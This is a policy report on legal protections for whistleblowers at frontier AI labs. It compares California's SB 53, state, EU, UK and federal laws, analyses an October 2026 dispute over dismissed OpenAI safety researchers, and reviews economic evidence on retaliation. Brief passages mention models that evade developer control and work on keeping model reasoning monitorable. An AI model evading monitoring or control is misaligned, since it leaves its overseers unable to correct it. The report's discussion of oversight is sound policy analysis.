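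SB 53's duties for labs may prove more useful to whistleblowers than its clause about danger. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. When OpenAI quietly dropped a testing promise from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, an employee who objected could not point to a broken law. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, and any employee may report a failure to do so.

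Her protection also depends on whom she tells. For reports of danger, the text that FindLaw reproduces lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists, the public or outside safety organisations. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. According to LawAI, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law forbids retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for the belief. She could therefore be unprotected if she made an honest but poorly supported report and her identity became known.

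SB 53 is more generous to an employee who reaches court. She only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable, so the company loses if the judge thinks it only 60 per cent likely that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the ordinary civil standard, it would win. A judge can also grant an injunction early in the case, must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to grant one, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

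California's labour commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue. A lawsuit by a researcher who has lost shares worth millions should worry a lab much more.

Enforcement against the danger itself is even weaker. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the emergency services office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. LawAI also found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. So a court could protect a researcher's job after she made a protected disclosure, but the lab could carry on as before because no agency has clear power to act on her warning.

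### New York, Illinois and Europe

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Those states' general whistleblowing laws may matter more to someone reporting a danger. New York's covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about anything the person reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". As LawAI notes, significant harm to one person is enough to meet the danger standard. Whistleblowers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies or when they expect retaliation. A researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore have much broader protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

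Since January 2025, Illinois law has also protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The state's attorney general can sue employers who retaliate, so employees don't always have to pay for their own cases. No leading frontier lab has its headquarters in either state.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers almost anyone with a working connection to an organisation, including contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own work. California's law does not cover relatives, and LawAI thinks this matters because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Under the directive, an employee may report inside the organisation or straight to an authority. She may go public if the authority fails to act in time, usually within three months, or if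 she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to reports about breaches of that act. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, so an employee who says her lab has ignored such a risk may be reporting a breach. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

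Reports can go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted online tool that lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Reports made through the tool were confidential from the start, but legal protection for reports under the AI Act began more than eight months later.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a lab keeps its strongest models for internal use, it can argue that it has not placed them on the market, which would make their dangers harder to report under Article 87. Member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher dismissed in San Francisco would have trouble getting a European court to reinstate her.

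Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law is fairly helpful to them. Since 1998 it has protected workers, including many contractors, who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that telling their employer or a regulator is in the public interest. This protection applies even if nobody has broken a law. It can also cover disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions.

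### The federal proposals

Federal law gives private-sector AI staff only part of this protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees of AI companies nationwide who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would cover reports inside and outside the company and override contracts that force employees to take such disputes to private arbitration. Employees who faced retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages through the Labor Department and then the courts. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the current proposals. Koch, a co-author, runs AIWI, which helps such employees, so the praise is unsurprising, but the bill does avoid California's 50-victim threshold and the uncertainty there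 over who counts as safety staff.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this looked like the proposal's best chance of a vote. The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a vote of 50 to 46 was not enough to bring the committee's version to the floor, POGO, a Washington watchdog group, reported on 18 September. POGO thought the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the committee's text. That text does not include amendments awaiting a floor vote, so the negotiators would have to add the whistleblower protections themselves.

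The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections. In August, Sayidali and colleagues counted it as progress only "to an extent" and praised the Grassley proposals more fully. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Some staff at frontier AI companies have federal whistleblower protection because their employer is publicly traded. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. The Act has covered Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, since its founding, and Meta since its listing in 2012. It has also covered Anthropic's American staff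 since the company listed in late 2026. OpenAI was still private when it dismissed the three researchers in October. American courts have generally refused to apply the Act's protection to people who work abroad, so it gives DeepMind's London staff little protection.

To be protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, a safety researcher has to present her concern as one about investors. The law doesn't protect her if she tells her manager that a model might help someone build a weapon. It may if she says the company has told shareholders its models are under control when its own tests suggest otherwise. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain, so an employee who reasonably believes her company is hiding such an incident can report a breach of securities rules.

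A fired employee who claims retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the company meant to punish her. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case against the bank UBS, that she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision to fire her. But she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that is easy to miss if she spends the first few months looking for work.

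Private companies also sell securities, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations at those companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so an employee who complains only to her manager has no protection under it. The act was still the more useful of the two laws for OpenAI staff if they had evidence that the company had misled its investors.

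### Government staff and federal contractors

A federal employee who tests AI models has broader rights in some respects than a tester at a private lab. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal staff and protects disclosures of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee may disclose this information to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified.

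The leading case on what counts as such a danger involved Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In December 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the government dismissed her the following July. The federal appeals court told the board hearing her case to consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. The court later held that her remarks about the effects of thin patrols on one parkway met the standard, although she had not predicted a catastrophe. The board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, six and a half years after her dismissal.

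Some warnings about frontier AI fit the test better than others. A tester who can show that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen can point to a specific danger, a plausible route to harm and a very serious consequence. One who thinks that the next generation of models may be impossible to control is also warning of a very serious consequence, but can say much less about when it might happen or how likely it is, so a court might treat her warning as a disagreement about policy.

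Government staff usually complain first to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order their reinstatement. People at the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies have separate rules and no ordinary right to take a retaliation claim to court. Anyone with classified evidence must take it to approved recipients such as an inspector general. The board cannot review whether an agency was right to withdraw a security clearance, even though losing one can end a career just as dismissal can. Safety staff would come under these rules if a government project employed them directly.

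Discussions of AI often overlook two similar statutes that protect employees of federal contractors, one covering defence and space contracts and the other covering contracts with civilian agencies. Both forbid companies to punish staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee may report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the official overseeing the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. If the agency doesn't grant relief within 210 days, the employee can usually sue. Neither statute covers disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies.

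Labs that sell models to federal agencies are presumably contractors, so some of their safety staff may already have a protection much like the one Grassley proposes. An employee could argue that it covers dangers in the company's other work, because the clause on danger, unlike those on mismanagement and illegality, doesn't refer to a federal contract or grant. The company could reply that Congress was regulating contracts. OpenAI won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, but a court would also have to decide whether that type of agreement counts as a contract.

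The table compares the main laws with S.1792, which is still a proposal.

| Law | Who may report | Does it cover legal dangers? | To whom | Remedy and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only catastrophic ones | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit, early injunction, legal fees |
| California, general law | All employees | No | Government bodies, managers | Lawsuit; fine up to $10,000 |
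| New York, general law | Employees and individual contractors | Yes | Public bodies, supervisors | Lawsuit; penalty up to $10,000 |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Yes | Government bodies, supervisors | Lawsuit, by the employee or the state |
| EU directive with Article 87 | Almost anyone with a work connection | Only if they breach AI Act duties | Employer, authorities; the public on conditions | National courts |
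| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies | No | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Labor Department, then courts |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civilian staff | Yes | Anyone, unless the information is secret | Special Counsel and federal board |
| Federal contractor laws | Contractors' employees | Yes | Congress, inspectors general, some managers | Inspector general, then courts |
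| S.1792 (proposed) | AI company employees | Yes | Officials, Congress, managers | Labor Department, then courts |

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

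OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

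On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. By their account, Korbak followed the existing policies in an investigation for which the company was still writing the rules. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

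By contrast, OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she had told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, that were set to delete messages automatically. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI therefore had some reason to worry about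 leaks. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they were not the source of a September article in *The Information* about a model design that is harder to monitor.

The two sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders, but disagree about what the two men passed on and whether they had permission. Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

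These remarks would be the researchers' best evidence of why they lost their jobs, but they may not help under SB 53, because they point to conduct that the law doesn't protect. The three very likely count as covered employees, or at least Korbak and Balesni do. OpenAI would find that hard to deny if it sent them the annual notice of rights that the law allows it to use for covered employees. However, METR and Redwood Research are not government authorities or managers at OpenAI, so a company that dismisses someone for talking to METR has not, on the face of the statute, punished a protected disclosure.

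They would therefore need to show that something they told people inside OpenAI, or an authority, contributed to the dismissals. Balesni's discussions with executives about monitorability are the obvious candidate. A model that people can't monitor is more likely to evade its developer's control, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53. OpenAI would answer that he was advocating a policy and hadn't reported any specific danger. It might add that he was only doing his job. California's general law rules out that second defense by protecting reports made as part of an employee's duties, but SB 53's section on danger doesn't include that wording.

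The general law would also apply if any of the three told a manager that OpenAI was departing from its safety framework, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that such a report counts even if the manager already knew. In their letter, the researchers accuse OpenAI of chilling open debate but not of breaking the law, though they may have said more in private.

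If the researchers got past this stage, OpenAI would have the harder task. It would need clear rules, evidence that each person broke them, and preferably examples of other employees it dismissed for similar conduct. The researchers' remark that the company was writing its policies during the investigation would count against OpenAI, as would any executive's encouragement of Balesni's work. Messages passing model designs to Greenblatt would strongly support the company's case. Deleted messages prove little by themselves, because security-minded people routinely set their messages to delete automatically, though a court can hold missing evidence against someone who destroyed it while expecting a lawsuit.

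Wang would have to connect her dismissal to a protected report in the same way. She wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If the email was OpenAI's real reason for dismissing her, no whistleblowing law covers her, however harsh the punishment was. Her case would be stronger if she could show that colleagues who made similar mistakes kept their jobs.

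The federal proposals would not obviously have changed the outcome. S.1792 would lower the danger threshold, but it also lists officials, legislators and people inside the company as recipients, not outside evaluators. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so METR's own staff would be unprotected if they reported something about OpenAI. Meanwhile, the labs have promised to rely more on such evaluators. On 12 September Altman called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea. OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president signed it.

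A company that admits outside auditors still needs rules about what they may see, and it can't leave that decision to each employee. Korbak and his colleagues asked for such rules in their letter. Until a lab writes these rules down, an employee who works with outsiders has to rely on her managers to remember what they approved.

At the end of October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Their letter cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to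 keep releases on schedule.

Constantin does not say that those two employees were among the three. Their warning is much closer to what SB 53 protects than a conversation with METR is, because they told people with authority over them about a particular failure before it did any harm. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the documents behind both episodes, but the Democrats who wrote to Altman were in the minority in the House and could not compel an answer.

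## Evidence on job alternatives, retaliation and speaking up

Rival employers and whistleblowing laws both reduce what safety staff lose if their employer punishes them for speaking up. That matters only if people speak up more when they have less to lose. Economists have tested this mostly on ordinary workers who could report unsafe workplaces, harassment or fraud, so applying their results to people who earn millions takes some care.

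### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

The most direct test uses unemployment benefits, which American states set. When a state raises them, an employee fired for complaining loses less income, though her workplace is as dangerous as before. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in these benefits. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the additional complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

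Sussek (2023) points out in *Minority Whistleblowers* that the public records of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, contain only complaints tied to enforcement, and that earlier researchers, including Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, mostly had to work with selected cases like these. If inspectors also became more active in states that raised benefits, recorded complaints would rise even if employees complained no more than before.

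Unemployment benefits also differ from a rival's job offer because American states generally pay them to people who lose their jobs, not to people who quit. Higher benefits therefore make dismissal less painful without making it easier to leave. A rival's offer does both, so a study of benefits can't test Hirschman's worry that people who can easily leave are less likely to speak up.

### Harassment complaints in good and bad job markets

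Evidence about the whole job market is more relevant. In anonymous surveys, about 1 in 28 American workers reports being sexually harassed at work in the past year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. That is roughly one charge for every 390 victims. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, suspected that employers used the threat of dismissal to keep the rest from filing. The share of harassment cases that also involved retaliation rose from 52 per cent in 2000 to 72 per cent in 2015.

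Researchers can't count the charges that victims never file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of filed charges. They reasoned that a victim files only if the harassment is bad enough to justify risking her job. When losing the job would hurt more, people with weaker cases drop out first, and a larger share of the remaining charges has merit. Suppose 100 victims have cases that range evenly from trivial to extreme, and the agency upholds the worst 20. If the worst 50 file, 40 per cent of the charges have merit. If only the worst 40 file, the share rises to 50 per cent, although the amount of harassment is the same and ten more people stay silent.

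Between 2000 and 2016, each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state and industry raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Even a rise of five points, about what the United States saw in the Great Recession, would raise that probability by only about 3 per cent.

A cut in unemployment benefits had a much larger effect. In 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20. The most an unemployed person could get from the state fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. The cut also made people ineligible for a further 47 weeks of federal benefits. The share of charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30 per cent, relative to other states. If the number of charges with merit stayed the same, a 30 per cent rise in their share would mean about 23 per cent fewer charges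 in total.

The agency also counts a case as having merit when the company settles. Victims who badly need money might settle more readily in a bad job market, which would raise the share of cases with merit even if nobody kept quiet. But Dahl and Knepper got similar results when they separated settlements from the agency's own findings. They also found that Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose by about 12 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in the unemployment rate, while formal charges hardly changed. Searches are a crude measure of harassment, but this difference suggests that people felt less free to complain when unemployment was higher.

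These results are some evidence against Hirschman's suggestion that people with nowhere to go complain more. Victims seem most willing to file a charge in a strong job market, when they can also quit more easily. They may quit and then file, since the law gives them 180 days to do so and someone who has already found another job has less to fear from her old employer.

### Few employers, restrictive contracts and a regulator that acts

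Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, mentions in its summary of Dahl and Knepper's work that a shortage of alternative employers can make people more afraid of retaliation. That is a reasonable inference, but Dahl and Knepper measured unemployment, which can be low even where one employer provides all the jobs in a particular field.

The closest evidence on contracts concerns non-disclosure agreements, not non-competes. Dahl and Knepper cite a 2021 study by Jason Sockin and colleagues of state laws on these agreements. Where the law limited the agreements more, employees rated their firms lower, and more of their reviews mentioned bullying or harassment. The agreements were supposed to protect trade secrets, but they had apparently also been suppressing ordinary complaints. A non-compete might discourage complaints by leaving a dismissed worker with fewer jobs to go to, but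 it doesn't forbid anyone to speak, so its effect could be quite different.

People may also keep quiet because they expect nobody to act on what they report. OSHA used to issue press releases only for fines above a certain size, so Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, could compare places with fines on either side of that threshold. They examined 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. After a press release, tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent, from roughly 4.7 to 5.5 per county and industry over six months. Inspections and detected violations also rose, but the effect then wore off.

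Tips did not rise significantly when the news media ignored the press release. They rose mainly in states where many workers belong to unions, and Heese and Leonelli attribute this to the help unions give members who fear retaliation. A union gives workers some security even if it can't offer them another employer. This suggests that staff of a single controller could still be willing to speak up if they could organise and someone outside would act on what they said.

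Public attention may have a similar effect. Using a complete set of OSHA complaints, Sussek found that complaints rose during Pride Month in counties where the law did not explicitly protect LGBTQ+ employees, compared with counties where it did. In a survey experiment, LGBTQ+ respondents were also more willing to report misconduct in June than in April, and less worried about retaliation. A boss presumably finds it more awkward to punish someone while the public is watching. The surge of interest in AI risk after Jacob Coxon's resignation may therefore have protected other critics for a while.

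### Cash rewards and unvested shares

Governments can also offset a whistleblower's losses by paying her. The American False Claims Act lets people sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money it recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that after appeals-court decisions increased these rewards, people filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger percentage of them. The additional suits were therefore probably not much weaker than the earlier ones.

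Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after studying 216 cases of corporate fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 18 per cent of the cases. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills, they exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, but healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain all of it.

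In *Whistleblowing*, a review of the research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) mention the three economists' finding that journalists who broke a story about fraud were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues at the same newspaper or magazine. Employees faced such poor prospects that Dyck and his co-authors were surprised that any of them talked.

Bigus and Momsen also cite a finding by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal that companies that granted more unvested stock options to rank-and-file employees had fewer external whistleblowers. Employees may have kept quiet to protect their options. But companies with something to hide may grant more options, or generous companies may give their staff less to complain about. If options do keep employees quiet, the effect will be large at frontier labs, because shares make up so much of their employees' pay.

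A reward would have to be very large to outweigh the company shares a researcher might lose. Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, and the law does not entitle whistleblowers to any of it. Even if it gave them 30 per cent, the maximum under the False Claims Act, a researcher would get at most $300,000.

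Large rewards have drawbacks too. Two of the theorists in Bigus and Momsen's review warn that someone who will get a percentage of the penalty may wait for the damage to grow before reporting it. Also, only 237 of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at American listed companies between 2004 and 2014 were substantiated. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model in which very high rewards reduce whistleblowing because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. At a frontier lab, safety staff would probably be among those who lost access to that information.

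### Bans on retaliatory dismissal

The best evidence that legal protection works comes from research on workplace injuries. From the 1970s on, many American states made an exception to employment at will that barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially as a result, and attribute 14 per cent of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this exception. It is unclear how much of this came from whistleblowing, because the exception also protected compensation claims, which give employers a financial reason to prevent accidents.

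It is less clear whether protection makes people more willing to report. Bigus and Momsen knew of only experimental evidence, and it was mixed. In one experiment, protection and rewards made American accountants more willing to report fraud inside their company but German accountants less willing. In another, protection encouraged justified reports but also unjustified ones from poor performers who wanted to keep their jobs. In a third, graduate students with auditing experience became less willing to report when a hotline policy vividly described the possible retaliation and the protection against it, perhaps because the description reminded them of the risk.

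Fear of retaliation can also change where people take their complaints. Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus found that employees were more likely to report outside the company when they expected extensive retaliation and had strong evidence. If a lab punishes internal critics, its staff could therefore complain less to managers and more to journalists, as long as they have somebody outside to tell.

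### What lists of known whistleblowers leave out

Studies of known whistleblowers show in more detail what happens to people who speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 43 per cent involved government bodies. Beri and Baker spent up to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the sources left some cases unclear.

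Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Four people (13 per cent) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually told someone outside.

These figures don't give the odds for the next whistleblower. Retaliation helps make a case famous, so lists of famous cases probably overstate how common it is. They also contain too few anonymous reports, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because a named person makes a better news story. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move a figure of 60 per cent by 17 or 18 points either way.

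A much larger sample suggests milder consequences. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to track up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. Their incomes were on average 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower afterwards. Rank-and-file staff lost the most, while managers lost little. This doesn't contradict Beri and Baker, because an average loss of 8 per cent could mean that half lost nothing and the other half lost 16 per cent. But a safety researcher who has learned about whistleblowing from famous cases and expects to lose her career is probably overestimating the danger.

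Neither sample includes anyone who kept quiet. Suppose one company would fire anyone who complained, so nobody does, while another never punishes anyone and 30 of its employees report problems. A researcher who samples only whistleblowers will find 30 people who came to no harm and may conclude that speaking up is safe, because the first company doesn't appear in the data. If a new law then persuaded some of the first company's staff to speak, and the company fired them anyway, recorded retaliation would rise even though people were freer to speak than before. Dahl and Knepper had to infer silence from the merit of the charges people filed and from Google searches. An anonymous survey of safety staff could measure it more directly by asking whether they had seen something they thought dangerous and, if so, whether they had told anyone.

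AIWI's 22 case studies, which it chose from more than 70, have the same gap. In all six cases about named people, the company changed something afterwards. Jack Poulson, for example, resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, which the company later abandoned. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, and is still out of work. Three of the six founded their own organisations. AIWI hopes insiders will read these stories before deciding what to do. But people whose warnings changed nothing are less likely to become well known, so readers may come away too hopeful.

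AIWI's anonymous cases suggest that hiding one's identity is becoming harder. In February 2026 insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and was comparing these with news stories based on leaks to find out who had seen the information. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of employees elsewhere in which 59 per cent thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously.

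### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

All of these studies come from economies with many employers. Nuclear weapons projects are the best-known examples of work that only one employer in a country offers.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the University of Liverpool, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He had begun work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. By his own account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner that March that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and he asked to leave.

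The security officers had a file that accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He told them he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

Rotblat went back to Liverpool and later became a professor at a London medical school, where he studied the effects of radiation. In the bargaining model's terms, he had a good outside option, but it gave him no influence over the project because Los Alamos had plenty of other physicists and no rival gained from his departure. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months after he left. The public learned nothing from his resignation at the time, because he did not publish a full account of his reasons until 1985.

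He became influential later. He signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto against nuclear weapons in 1955 and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. An independent career made this influence possible, but the influence came far too late to affect the bomb he had objected to.

### Andrei Sakharov and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

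Andrei Sakharov had more influence over his project than Rotblat had over his, but he had nowhere else to continue the work. He joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme in 1948 and became one of its leading designers. From the late 1950s he argued against nuclear tests because their fallout would kill people. In 1961 he put his objection to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who told him in front of other officials to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov stayed, and that October the Soviet Union tested a bomb he had helped to design, the largest ever exploded. The next year he tried and failed to prevent a test that he thought served no purpose.

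He had more success when he urged his minister to revive the idea of a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. Others had proposed the same thing years earlier, so it is hard to say how much difference he made, but he could raise it with a minister only because he was still in government.

Sakharov's dissent became public in 1968, about ten years after he had begun to object in private. His essay calling for cooperation with the West and intellectual freedom circulated in unofficial copies and then appeared in foreign newspapers. The authorities barred him from secret work, and Soviet weapons work continued without him. He could still work as a physicist, and in 1969 he took a much more junior position at the Moscow institute where he had begun his career.

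The Soviet state could also punish Sakharov in ways that no company could. It refused to let him travel to collect the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, it exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there until December 1986.

Sakharov argued from inside the programme for a decade, which fits Hirschman's idea that people who can't go elsewhere will stay and argue. He had access that few dissenters get, but won at most one partial success. Neither man's case fits a simple rule that people speak when they have another job. Rotblat had one and kept his reasons to himself for forty years, while Sakharov spoke in public knowing that he might lose nearly everything. Both were unusual, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same doubts and said nothing.

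### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

A researcher whose country has only one frontier employer might still find work abroad, unless the state stops her from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that a foreign government would detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans in advance and say afterwards whom they had met. Soon after, The Information reported that some staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had handed over their passports and could not travel freely. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

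None of these people had publicly complained that AI was dangerous. China also has several competing labs, so a researcher there can change employers without leaving the country. But a government that keeps researchers in the country to protect secrets or block a sale can do the same to a dissenter. She could then work only for employers in her own country, and if there were only one, offers from labs abroad wouldn't help her.

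### How well the evidence carries over to AI researchers

Pay is the most obvious difference between AI researchers and the people in these studies. Even before the cut, North Carolina paid an unemployed worker at most $535 a week. The researcher in the bargaining example, on $1 million a year, earns about $19,000 a week, so changes in unemployment benefits would hardly affect her, though unvested shares and access to frontier models might affect her a great deal. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. A researcher who has already sold shares worth several million dollars may be less afraid of dismissal than anyone in Dahl and Knepper's data, because she can afford never to work again.

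Most of these findings concern problems that an OSHA inspector or an auditor can check, such as a missing machine guard or a false invoice. They therefore apply better to a researcher who reports that her lab skipped a promised test than to one who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless.

| Evidence | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits and job markets | Moderately for direction, poorly for size | Fear of loss is similar, but the sums are tiny beside a researcher's pay |
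| Unvested stock options | Well, if the options cause the silence | Labs pay their staff largely in shares |
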